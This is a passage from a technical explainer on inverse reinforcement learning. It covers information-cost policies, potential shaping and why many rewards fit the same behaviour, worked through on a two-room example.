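Here p(a) is the *default*, the probability of each action if the agent takes no account of the state, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term charges the agent for departing from its default. The inverse temperature β now sets a price: one bit costs 0.69/β units of reward, or about 0.35 at β = 2. (The 0.69 is ln 2, which converts bits to the natural logarithms in the formula.)

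The solution is

π*(a|s) = p(a) × exp(β × Q(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this equation to give Q(s,a) = (1/β) × [ln(π*(a|s)/p(a)) + ln Z(s)], and put that into the agent's objective. The default cancels, which leaves

(1/β) × [ln Z(s) − D(π || π*)]

Because the agent's policy has no effect on Z(s) and D is never negative, the agent does best by making D zero, which means following π* exactly. With a very high β the agent is still optimal, but as β goes to zero its policy approaches the default.

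If the agent can also choose its default, the one that minimises the average penalty is the overall frequency with which it takes each action. The average penalty is then I(S;A)/β, the mutual information between state and action divided by β. Because the default and the policy now depend on each other, the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* updates them in turn. Peng and colleagues note that it always reaches the best solution, provided the first guess gives some probability to every action the solution uses.

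Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two rooms the agent is in, and take the optimal agent's Q values as given. The best default is then 50% for each action, and the solution is the Boltzmann-rational agent. The table compares this agent with two others at β = 2.

| How the agent chooses | Average value | Information used | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1.25 | 0 bits | 1.25 |
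| Takes the better action 73% of the time | 1.37 | 0.16 bits | 1.31 |
| Always takes the better action | 1.50 | 1 bit | 1.15 |

Going from 73% to 100% correct choices would gain the agent 0.13 in value but require another 0.29 in information. The original Boltzmann model assumed the 73% rate, whereas here it is the best the agent can do given how heavily information counts against value.

### Reading the values back

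An observer who knows the policy, the default and β can run the formula backwards:

(1/β) × ln(π(a|s)/p(a)) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) × ln Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state. The observer therefore learns how much better one action is than another in the same state, but cannot compare actions in different states.

The default matters most when some states are much more common than others. Suppose a ten-sided die now puts the agent in B nine times out of ten, and β = 6. The agent stays 94.2% of the time overall. It moves on 55.3% of its visits to A and on only 0.3% of its visits to B. An observer who wrongly assumed a 50% default would conclude that moving from A is worth just 0.04 more than staying there, and that staying in B is worth 0.96 more than leaving. Both differences are really 0.5. With the correct default, the calculation for A is

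(1/6) × [ln(0.553/0.058) − ln(0.447/0.942)] = 0.5

and the same calculation for B also gives 0.5. What looked like a weak preference in A was a habit of staying that the agent had picked up in B.

When β is low enough, the agent acts entirely from habit. It moves from A only when exp(0.5β) is greater than 9, the odds of being in B, which requires β above about 4.4. Below that it stays wherever it is, although moving from A would still gain it 0.5. An observer who sees an agent stay in the wrong room should therefore consider habit as well as preference, bad planning and false beliefs. If the agent never moves, both π and p are zero for moving, so the backward formula gives no value for that action.

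β sets the scale of the answer, because doubling the reward and halving β still leaves the policy unchanged. The default and the number of bits used stay the same too, so knowing them does not help. Nor would the choices change if every action in a state became more valuable by the same amount, which is the effect that potential shaping has on Q.

Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, reaches the same kind of policy by penalising the agent for *regret*, the value it loses by not taking the best action. Regret in a state is the largest Q minus the Q of the chosen action. Switching from value to regret therefore changes only the sign and a constant for that state, so an agent that minimises regret behaves identically to one that maximises value.

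### Where the default comes from

If the default is the agent's own average behaviour in the task, an observer can estimate it by counting actions. But an agent may bring habits from other tasks. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) train agents on several tasks with a shared default that has no information about which task the agent is doing. Like the habit π₀ that Strouse and colleagues used, the best shared default is an average of the policies for the separate tasks, here weighted by how likely each task is given what has happened so far. An observer could not work out that average from a record of one task.

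Their default can also depend on the state, which makes matters worse for the observer. Suppose the β = 2 agent moves from A 73% of the time. It may have an even default and prefer to be in B. But it may instead have a habit of moving from A 88% of the time and think that staying is worth 0.5 more, a preference that brings the figure down to 73%. More generally, take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any set of values at all. The default

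p(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp(−β × Q(s,a)) / (a number that makes the total 1)

makes that policy the best one for those values. Without some limit on the default, behaviour says nothing about value.

Tirumala and colleagues point out that a default with access to everything the policy uses would become a copy of the policy. The information penalty would then be zero, and the backward formula would give all the actions in a state the same value. The calculation can tell actions apart only because it requires one default for all states, or for all tasks, so the observer needs a reason to believe that the agent's habits don't vary between them.

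### Habits and attention in people

*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work that treats a person's policy as a communication channel with limited capacity. The person gets as much value as possible while keeping I(S;A) below some number of bits. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman call this *policy compression*. It predicts that people with little capacity lean towards whatever they do most often, as the agent with a habit of staying did, and make most of their mistakes in rare situations that call for an unusual response. A Boltzmann-rational agent with an even default makes mistakes just as often in rare situations as in common ones, if the stakes are the same.

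The papers in the survey differ over which states to average across. Some fix the frequency of each state in advance, while others, including Lai and Gershman, use the frequencies that the policy produces. In the second case, an agent that learns to reach B and stay there rarely visits A, which strengthens its habit of staying.

Economists study a similar trade-off under the name *rational inattention*. They can test whether someone is weighing reward against the effort of attention without assuming that mutual information measures that effort. Suppose a woman has to say whether a screen has more red dots or more blue ones. A right answer earns 50 cents in some rounds and a dollar in others, and the screens are equally hard. She is right 80% of the time for 50 cents and 70% of the time for a dollar, so one round of each earns her an average of $1.10. If she had swapped how she looked at the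 two kinds of screen, she would have averaged $1.15 for the same total effort. If she wants the money, no measure of effort that stays the same across rounds can explain her choices. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean developed revealed-preference tests of this type in 2015.

The test works because the information penalty, whatever its form, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. An observer can therefore use it to infer goals without knowing β or the default. If she had been right 70% of the time for 50 cents and 80% for a dollar, her record would have been consistent with wanting the money and would have ruled out a preference for the smaller prize. The test does not show how much more she values the dollar.

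Measuring information by mutual information gives a sharper prediction. With an even default, doubling the stakes doubles the log odds of a right answer. Someone who is right 73% of the time for 50 cents should therefore be right 88% of the time for a dollar. If her accuracy rose only to 80%, she could still be trading reward against attention, but mutual information would be the wrong measure of that attention.

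An agent can also make a mistake before it decides, by not looking carefully. Peng and colleagues model this with two stages, one for perception and one for action, each with its own penalty on processing information. In their example, an imaginary animal meets other animals of different sizes. It should flee from all the large ones. Each kind of small animal needs its own method of hunting, while a single general method works as well as any other on the medium ones. If the penalty on perception is high, the animal should not try to tell the medium ones apart.

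An observer sees only the animal's size and the hunter's response, so the observed response probabilities are averages over everything the hunter might have perceived. These averages do not generally have the form p(a) × exp(βQ)/Z, so the backward formula can give the wrong values. For example, a hunter that misjudged a small animal's size and therefore chose the wrong method would seem not to care much which method it used.

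### Looking further ahead

So far the agent has paid only for the choice in front of it. Tishby and Polani add up the cost over the rest of the agent's life and call it *information-to-go*. It measures how far the future states and actions depart from a simple guess that treats each of them as independent of the rest. If J(s,a) is the information-to-go after taking action a in state s, then

J(s,a) = average of [ln(P(s'|s,a)/p̂(s')) + ln(π(a'|s')/p(a')) + J(s',a')]

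where s' and a' are the next state and action. The equation works like the one for Q, with information in place of reward. The first term is the information in the environment's response, measured against a prior p̂ that makes all states equally likely. The second is the information the agent uses for its next choice. An agent that minimises J − βQ follows the policy

π(a|s) = p(a) × exp(β × Q(s,a) − J(s,a)) / Z(s)

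The backward formula now returns Q(s,a) − J(s,a)/β, up to a constant for each state, so the penalty for future information looks like part of the action's value. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally long, but the choices on one of them take 3 more bits. At β = 2, those bits carry a penalty of 1.04 units of reward. An observer who left them out would conclude that the easier route offered an extra 1.04 units of reward. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) studies agents whose current decisions reduce the amount of sensory information they have to process later.

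The penalty on information in the environment's response can make the agent favour uncertain results. In a world of 16 states, the penalty is 4 bits for an action with a certain result and 3 bits for one that leads to either of two states with equal probability. If everything else is equal, the agent prefers the second action, and an observer might mistake this for a taste for risk.

The observer can correct for both effects by calculating J and adding J/β back. J depends only on the policy, the default, the prior over states and the environment's probabilities, but the observer must know all of these, and an error in any of them changes the inferred value.

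Tishby and Polani tried their method on a small maze in which the agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the far corner. With a low β, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to arrive. As β rose, its path became more direct. In the limit of very high β, the agent takes a shortest route, and the method selects the policy with the lowest information-to-go among those that are equally good. An agent that always takes the same one of two equally short routes may therefore have no preference for anything along the way. Tishby and Polani reported that their calculations converged on a single policy for every finite β, but did not prove that this always happens.

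Tirumala and colleagues use a version that applies the penalty only to the agent's own choices and discounts later penalties along with later rewards. In the two rooms, with β = 2 and an even default, the value of being in A falls from 1 to 0.62 and the value of being in B from 2 to 1.62. The difference is still 1, so the agent still takes the better action 73% of the time. Future penalties cancel because the agent faces an equally difficult choice in either room, but they would not cancel in a maze with a simple side and a complicated side.

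### What counts as an action

The amount of information a policy needs also depends on what the observer counts as the same action. If the agent is equally likely to be in either room, the optimal policy needs 1 bit when the actions are "stay" and "move", because the agent has to know where it is. If the actions are instead "go to A" and "go to B", where going to the room it is already in means staying there, the agent makes the same movements but always chooses "go to B", so the policy needs 0 bits. An agent that walks back and forth for ever needs 0 bits with "stay" and "move", but 1 bit with "go to A" and "go to B".

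The names matter because the agent uses the same default in both rooms. Always choosing "go to B" is an optimal default in both rooms, but no single default for "stay" and "move" suits both. If the default were fixed at 50% for each action, the optimal policy would require 1 bit of information under either pair of names.

Renaming the actions can therefore change what the model predicts. If information is measured over "stay" and "move", the agent takes the better action 73% of the time at β = 2. If it is measured over "go to A" and "go to B", the agent takes the better action every time at any β above zero, because doing so requires no information. An observer who saw perfect behaviour and assumed the first pair of names would conclude that β was infinite. An observer who assumed the second pair would learn almost nothing about β, and so almost nothing about how much the agent valued being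 in B.

Tishby and Polani show how easy it is to redescribe the actions in a task. They replace each junction in a maze with a roundabout, where an agent can only continue or turn off, and leave the rest of the maze unchanged. The agent now needs a default over "continue" and "turn off" instead of over several directions, and the number of choices on each route changes.

One way to settle the question is to look at the agent's body. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, argues that the information an agent needs depends on how its controller connects to the world. If a robot has a motor command that drives it towards a lamp in B from wherever it is, "go to B" is a real action for it. If it has only commands for staying still and going through the door, it must find out which room it is in. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational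 Costs of Decision Density* compares a normal world with a "twisted" one in which actions are mislabelled, and also examines what happens when an agent can choose a whole sequence of actions at once. An observer who has only a film of the agent's movements must also assume which actions the agent can choose from.

### Compressing outcomes instead of behaviour

The LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) links goals to compression in a different way from the account above. It applies compression to the state of the world that an agent brings about, and does not penalise the agent's choices.

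The argument uses a basic fact of information theory. The best code for a probability distribution q gives outcome x a length of −log₂ q(x) bits, so likely outcomes get short codes. Now take any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, choose a positive number α, and set

q(x) = 2^(α × u(x)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − α × u(x). Higher utility means a shorter code, and the average length is log₂ Z minus α times the average utility. An agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in this code.

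In the two-room example, suppose the outcome is the room the agent ends up in, with a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. With α = 1, q assigns probability 2/3 to B and 1/3 to A, which gives code lengths of 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so an agent that goes to B gets the shorter description. A code based on α = 3 has lengths of 0.17 and 3.17 bits and leads to the same choices. For an agent that wants A, the lengths are swapped.

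Johnswentworth splits the average code length into two parts: the entropy of the outcome, and the divergence between the actual distribution of outcomes and q. On this reading, the agent makes the world more predictable and more like the model q, but lowering one part can raise the other. An agent that matched q exactly would end up in B two-thirds of the time, with an average length of 0.92 bits. Always ending up in B departs from q but reduces the average length to 0.58 bits. The agent's task reduces to making the world look like q only if the entropy is fixed.

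An agent that uses less information per choice can have outcomes that take longer to describe. When the actions are "stay" and "move", the optimal agent uses 1 bit of information per choice, and its final room has zero entropy. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin uses no information, and its final room has 1 bit of entropy.

The number of bits by which an agent narrows down the outcome does not measure its effort either. One commenter on the post imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall of 100 cubbyholes, in ten rows of ten. One person wants to fill the bottom row and another the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, a reduction of 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Johnswentworth replied that the energy could have been used for other purposes, so a full calculation has to include the rest of the world.

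Another commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many holes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so this person seems to want a world that is harder to describe. Johnswentworth answered that the code can give smooth walls even longer descriptions. The same answer works for any preference over a finite set of outcomes. For goods without an upper limit, such as paperclips, Z can be infinite, so no ordinary code exists. He proposes comparing differences in code length instead, which remain finite.

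In Dennett's test, a shorter description counted in a pattern's favour because its length included the bits needed to state the pattern. Here the observer builds the code from the goal without counting the bits needed to state that code. If an agent ends up in B, that outcome takes 0.58 bits under the code for wanting B and 1.58 bits under the code for wanting A. This 1-bit difference is evidence about the goal only if there is a reason, from outside the identity, to expect the agent to succeed. An agent that wants A may still end up in B if it is clumsy or thinks the door is locked.

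## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer of the two rooms can rule out the agent's clumsiness and false beliefs. The observer knows where each action leads, that the discount factor is 0.5 and that the agent plans perfectly. After watching long enough, the observer also knows the agent's exact policy, which is to move from A and stay in B. Only the reward is unknown, and many rewards would produce this policy.

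### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from an optimal controller's decisions. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy, for agents that always act for the best and rewards that depend only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same reward on the current step, so they differ only in where they lead. The policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to a next state that is worth more on average. In matrix form, the condition is

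(P_π − P_a) × (I − γP_π)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0, for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π gives the probability of each next state under the policy, and P_a gives these probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ × R is the value of each state under the policy, and P_π − P_a is the difference in next-state probabilities between following the policy and taking action a.

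In the two rooms, an agent that goes to B and stays there has V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B). Being in B next is at least as good as being in A if 2R(B) ≥ R(A) + R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B meet this condition, as do 0 and 1,000,000, or −5 and −4.9.

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in any task, because every state is then worth zero and no action is better than another. The same is true of any constant reward. An observer could exclude these cases by requiring the policy to be strictly better than the alternatives, but a reward of 0.001 in B would still meet that requirement.

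Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest margin, within some limit on the size of the reward. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives a reward of −1 in A and 1 in B. That is the original reward doubled and then lowered by 1, so in this case it ranks all policies correctly. But the analyst supplies the preference for a wide margin, and nothing in the agent's behaviour supports it.

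If each action can have its own reward, the observer can also assign 1 to every action the agent actually takes and 0 to any other. This reward represents a desire to do exactly what the agent did, so it fits any record. When the agent cares about the future, some positive amounts fail, so Cao and colleagues are not quite right to say that any would do. Suppose the reward is 1 for moving from A and 0.01 for staying in B. Staying in B for ever is then worth 0.02, while walking back and forth is worth 0.67 from B, so the agent would leave B.

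### Moving reward from one step to another

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell identified a family of changes to the reward that never affect the optimal policy. They were thinking of designers, who often add bonuses to help an agent learn faster, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns. Suppose a designer gives the agent an extra reward of 2 each time it moves from A to B. The agent now does best by walking back and forth forever, which is worth 2.67 from B, while staying at B is worth 2.

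The bonus would be safe if the agent had to give it back on leaving B, with an adjustment for discounting. Potential shaping does this by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s', where the potential Φ is any function of states the designer chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the optimal policies then stay the same, for any original reward and any effects of the actions. They also proved that any bonus without this form changes the optimal policy for some reward in some environment.

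The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path that starts in s₀. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), because it comes a step later. The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, which leaves γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). The later intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and discounting shrinks the final term towards zero. The total reward from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the best policy is still the best.

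In the two rooms, take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2:

| Choice | Old reward | Added | New reward | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move to B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An agent that stays in B now receives discounted rewards of 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, so V(B) = 4. An agent in A receives −1 for moving to B, and the value of B is discounted by one step, so V(A) = −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The old values were 1 for A and 2 for B, and each has changed by −Φ. Moving from A is still 0.5 better than staying, and staying in B is still 0.5 better than leaving.

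Someone who looked only at the new rewards would describe a very different agent, one that dislikes entering B and whose largest available reward is for leaving. It still goes to B because the reward of 2 per step there outweighs the penalty for entering, and it stays because it would get the reward of 3 for leaving only once. Even if it came straight back, leaving would be worth 3.5 in total, compared with 4 for staying.

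Shaping resembles a change in accounting. In the 1980s, Rust modelled a manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. One set of books might charge the full price of a new engine in the month the manager buys it. Another might charge part of the price each month as the old engine wears out, and the remainder at replacement. If the accountants handle interest correctly, the two totals differ by an amount that depends only on how worn the engine was at the start. A manager who minimises either total will replace the engine at the same mileage, so the replacement dates cannot show which total he is minimising.

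### One free number per state

The shaping theorem gives some of the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. For agents that value randomness in their own choices, Cao and colleagues found all of them. Such an agent's reward includes a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of its choice at each step, and its policy is

π(a|s) = exp(β × (Q(s,a) − V(s)))

where Q and V now include the future bonuses. Taking logarithms, and writing Q as this step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives

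r(s,a) = (1/β) × ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × average V(s')

The observer knows π, β, γ and where the actions lead, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that putting any function v of states in place of V gives a reward that produces the observed policy, and that every reward that produces that policy can be obtained this way.

Any v works. If the agent has this reward and the next state is worth v(s'), then Q(s,a) = (1/β) × ln π(a|s) + v(s). For this kind of agent, the value of a state is (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s,a)), where the sum runs over the actions. This equals v(s) because the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, so v satisfies the agent's value equations. Those equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so v must be the true value function for that reward.

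The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so behaviour determines such an agent's reward only up to shaping. The same holds for the Boltzmann-rational agent, because its choices also depend only on differences in value between actions in the same state.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The two rooms have four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers are free. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 rewards, and the policy supplies 300 numbers, so 100 remain free however long the observer watches. One free number only raises or lowers every reward by the same amount. The others change how much of an action's appeal comes from the present step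 and how much from what follows.

For the β = 2 agent, three choices of v give the rewards below.

| Choice | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 1.31, v(B) = 2.31 | v(A) = 1.31, v(B) = 4.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B | −0.16 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in B | −0.16 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave B | −0.66 | 1 | 3 |

The middle column is the original reward, and the last column is the shaped one. In the column where v is zero, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, divided by β, so the agent gets more reward for whatever it does more often. The reward is the same for moving to B and for staying there, and nothing in it favours B. An agent with this reward does not need to look ahead, because every state has a value of zero. This reward is close to a restatement of the earlier two-entry table.

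Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the agent as though it cared only about the current step. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, deliberately use the logarithm of the policy in place of the true reward in calculations where every reward that fits the behaviour would give the same answer.

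Economists had established this ambiguity earlier. Kang cites Rust's 1994 work and credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that rewards consistent with the same choices differ essentially only by shaping. Their model has no entropy bonus, but it predicts the same records of behaviour as the model with one, so the result applies to both. Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state by convention before they estimate the rest.

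Cao and colleagues wrote their proofs for finite sets of states and actions, but a helicopter pilot can hold the stick at any angle in a continuous range. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. The free number per state becomes a free function of the state, which can differ from step to step.

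Their theorem also lets the reward vary freely on events with probability zero. Suppose a pilot's reward included a huge prize for a stick angle of exactly 5 degrees. If the pilot's choices are spread smoothly over a range of angles, the probability of choosing exactly that one is zero, so the prize would not affect the behaviour. Nor would the reward in any situation that never arises.

### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

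A perfect agent's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. It goes to B whether the reward there is 0.01, 1 or 10. An agent with β = 2 takes the better action 50.2% of the time if the reward is 0.01, 73% if it is 1 and 99.995% if it is 10. An observer who knows β can calculate the exact difference in value from each of these percentages. The perfect agent's policy gives only inequalities such as R(B) ≥ R(A), which leave far more rewards possible.

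We can also learn from noisy choices how the agent ranks the options it likes less. If a commuter always takes the best of three routes, we can't tell how the other two compare. If a commuter with β = 1 takes the routes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the best route is worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than the second, which is worth ln(20/10) = 0.69 more than the third.

Noisy agents also visit more of their environment. A perfect agent that starts in B never leaves, so the observer never finds out what it would do in A. Cao and colleagues point out that an agent with an entropy bonus eventually takes every action. If every state can be reached from every other, a long enough record will show the whole policy and where every action leads.

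These advantages depend on the agent making a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. An agent that makes mistakes 5% of the time whatever the stakes reveals no more about the size of the reward than a perfect one, and an observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule would infer a precise but false size from its mistakes.

The noise must also be frequent enough to observe. At β = 50, the agent would leave B about once in 72 billion visits. In principle that rate determines the difference in value, but no real record would be long enough to measure it. In practice, a nearly perfect agent's rewards are therefore as hard to infer as a perfect agent's, even though the two cases differ under the theorem.

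### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate give a general way to decide whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose. They treat each kind of data as a function of the reward and put two rewards in the same class if they would produce identical data. With perfect data, an observer can work out which class contains the true reward, but not which reward in that class it is. The table compares the original two-room reward with the shaped reward and with one ten times as large.

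| What the observer knows | Original and shaped | Original and ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Same data | Same data |
| The Boltzmann-rational policy at β = 2 | Same data | Different data |
| The action values, Q | Different data | Different data |

We can also group rewards by the answer they imply to the observer's question. The data are good enough if any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish belong to the same group. Someone who only wants to know the best policy could use any of these kinds of data, because going to B and staying there is best under all three rewards in the table. Someone who wants to know how much better it is to stay in B than to leave needs at least the noisy policy, because the difference is 0.5 under the original and shaped rewards but 5 under the larger one.

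Skalse and Abate also prove that if a kind of data cannot distinguish between two rewards, nothing computed from that data can either. So when several rewards produce the same policy, even a better algorithm or a larger neural network cannot determine from the policy alone which one the agent has.

The numerical distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether confusing them would matter. Suppose one reward gives 0.01 in room A and 0 in room B, and another gives 0 in A and 0.01 in B. They differ by only 0.01 in each room, but a perfect agent would go to A under the first and B under the second. The original and shaped rewards differ by as much as 2, yet they rank every policy in the same order. For this reason, Skalse and Abate criticise earlier work that measures error by the ordinary distance between rewards.

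Shaping does not affect comparisons between policies in an unchanged environment. Suppose a hospital has a record of its doctors' decisions and wants to know how much better or worse a proposed treatment rule would score than current practice, by the doctors' own standards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the decisions gives the same difference in score, provided that patients respond to treatment as before and the discount factor is the same. The hospital can therefore use the logarithm of the doctors' policy as the reward without finding the true one.

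The two-room example confirms this. Under the original reward, an agent that starts in A gets a total of 1 if it goes to B and stays there, and 0 if it stays in A forever. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the β = 2 policy, divided by β (the v = 0 reward in the earlier table), the totals are −0.31 and −1.31. The totals mean little on their own, but the difference between them is 1 under both rewards.

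The hospital could also stop offering a treatment and predict what the doctors would choose instead, because shaping still cancels when the remaining options are compared. An analyst can likewise predict the effect of a known charge on one action, such as a tax on buying a new car. The charge lowers every candidate reward for that action by the same amount, so all the candidates still give the same prediction. This works only if the analyst knows how much the buyer cares about money and the tax doesn't change what happens to the car afterwards.

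Even in the same environment, the two rewards differ in how much they favour starting in B. Starting there is worth 1 more than starting in A under the original reward, and 3 more under the shaped reward. We can't infer from the agent's behaviour in the two rooms how strongly it would prefer to start in B, because no choice it makes in either room involves that comparison.

Shaping can badly distort predictions of behaviour in a changed environment. Suppose the door from A to B begins to stick, and only one attempt in four succeeds. Under the original reward, attempts carry no penalty, so the agent keeps trying, and being in A is worth 0.4. An observer who had settled on the shaped reward would expect a penalty of 1 for each attempt. Trying until the door opened would then be worth −0.8 and staying in A would be worth 0, so the observer would expect the agent to give up. Watching the agent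 at the sticking door would show which reward was wrong.

The mistake comes from subtracting the 1 for trying the door instead of for arriving in B. If the shaped reward subtracted it only when the agent got through, it would make the right prediction, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires. But in the original rooms every attempt succeeded, so no record from them could distinguish a penalty for trying from a penalty for arriving. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as the action so that their analysis covers such differences.

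Even with the penalty for entering B, the shaped reward can lead to different behaviour from the original if the discount factor changes. Suppose the agent becomes less patient, and γ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With the original reward, it still goes to B and stays there. With the shaped reward, it stays in A and leaves B. In A, it stays because entering B gives an immediate reward of −1, and the later rewards are now discounted too heavily to make up for it. In B, it leaves because leaving now is worth 3, while staying one more step and then leaving is worth 2.6. The two rewards led to the same behaviour at γ = 0.5 only because the shaping term was built with that value.

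Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but that the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one. This holds for perfect agents, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents with an entropy bonus.

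## Observations and assumptions that narrow the set of rewards

A change of setting can mislead an observer who has inferred the wrong reward, but it can also expose the mistake. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the two rooms, a perfect agent with the original reward still goes to B, while one with the shaped reward stays in A. If γ stays at 0.5 but the door from A opens only one time in five, the agent with the original reward keeps trying the door, while the one with the shaped reward chooses to stay in A.

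Noisy agents differ by degree. The table shows how often a β = 2 agent with an entropy bonus tries to move from A.

| Setting | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, working door | 73% | 73% |
| γ = 0.1, working door | 55% | 20% |
| γ = 0.5, door opens one time in five | 57% | 23% |

### Watching the agent in two settings

Cao and colleagues proved that two settings are often enough for agents of this kind. In the first setting, behaviour leaves one free number v(s) for each state. In the second it leaves another, w(s). If the reward and β are the same in both, the two formulas for the reward must agree for every state and action:

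(1/β) × ln π₁(a|s) + v(s) − γ₁ × average v(s') = (1/β) × ln π₂(a|s) + w(s) − γ₂ × average w(s')

With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns. The equations still hold if a constant is added to v and a matching constant to w, because a constant reward changes no choice. If solutions can differ only in this way, Cao and colleagues call the settings "value-distinguishing". They prove that in this case either the two policies fix the reward up to an added constant, or no reward fits both. If no reward fits both, the observer learns that some assumption was false.

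Suppose an observer sees 73% at γ = 0.5 and 55% at γ = 0.1. Let d = v(B) − v(A) and d' = w(B) − w(A). By the first record, moving from A earns 0.5 − 0.5d more than staying there, and staying in B earns 0.5 + 0.5d more than staying in A. By the second, these differences are 0.1 − 0.1d' and 0.1 + 0.9d'. The two records give the same values for both differences only if d and d' are 1. Moving from A therefore earns the same as staying, and a step in B earns 1 more than a step in A, which is the original reward.

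In larger tasks it is hard to see whether two settings are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the observer writes the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where T(a) lists the probabilities of each next state, and then stacks the results for all the actions. Two settings identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, the rank being the number of independent columns. The two rooms need a rank of 3. For the change in γ, the matrix is

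| | v(A) | v(B) | w(A) | w(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Move from A | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Move from B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |

We can find the rank from the column weights that make every row sum to zero. For the first two rows, each w must be −5/9 of the matching v. The third row then becomes 4/9 × (v(A) − v(B)) = 0, so v(A) must equal v(B). These weights are unique up to scaling, so the rank is 4 − 1 = 3 and the condition holds.

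For the sticking door, the two entries of 0.9 become 0.5, the third row becomes (1, −0.5, 0.6, −0.1), and the fourth becomes (−0.5, 1, −0.5, 1). Each w must now equal minus the matching v, and the third row again forces v(A) to equal v(B), so the rank is still 3. If nothing changed between the settings, the rank would be 2.

The sticking door distinguishes the shaped reward from the original only if the penalty is for trying the door. An agent that lost 1 for arriving in B would try the door 57% of the time, as the original agent does, and only the change in γ would distinguish the two.

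### How different the settings have to be

Passing the rank test may have little practical use. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49 pass it, but at 0.49 the agent with the original reward moves from A 72.7% of the time and the agent with the shaped reward 71.9%. An observer would need about 12,000 visits to A for the gap to be twice the sampling error, compared with about eight at a discount factor of 0.1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with angles between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each environment. The first angle is always zero because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in every environment. The larger the second angle, the better the inferred reward works in a new environment.

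The test can also give a false yes if the observer has to estimate where actions lead. Suppose the door opens half the time in both settings, but the estimates are 50% and 51%. The estimated matrix then has rank 3, although the true one has rank 2. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on how close the estimated matrix is to losing rank. For a working door and one that opens one time in five, the margin allows an error of about 17 percentage points in each estimate of how often the door opens.

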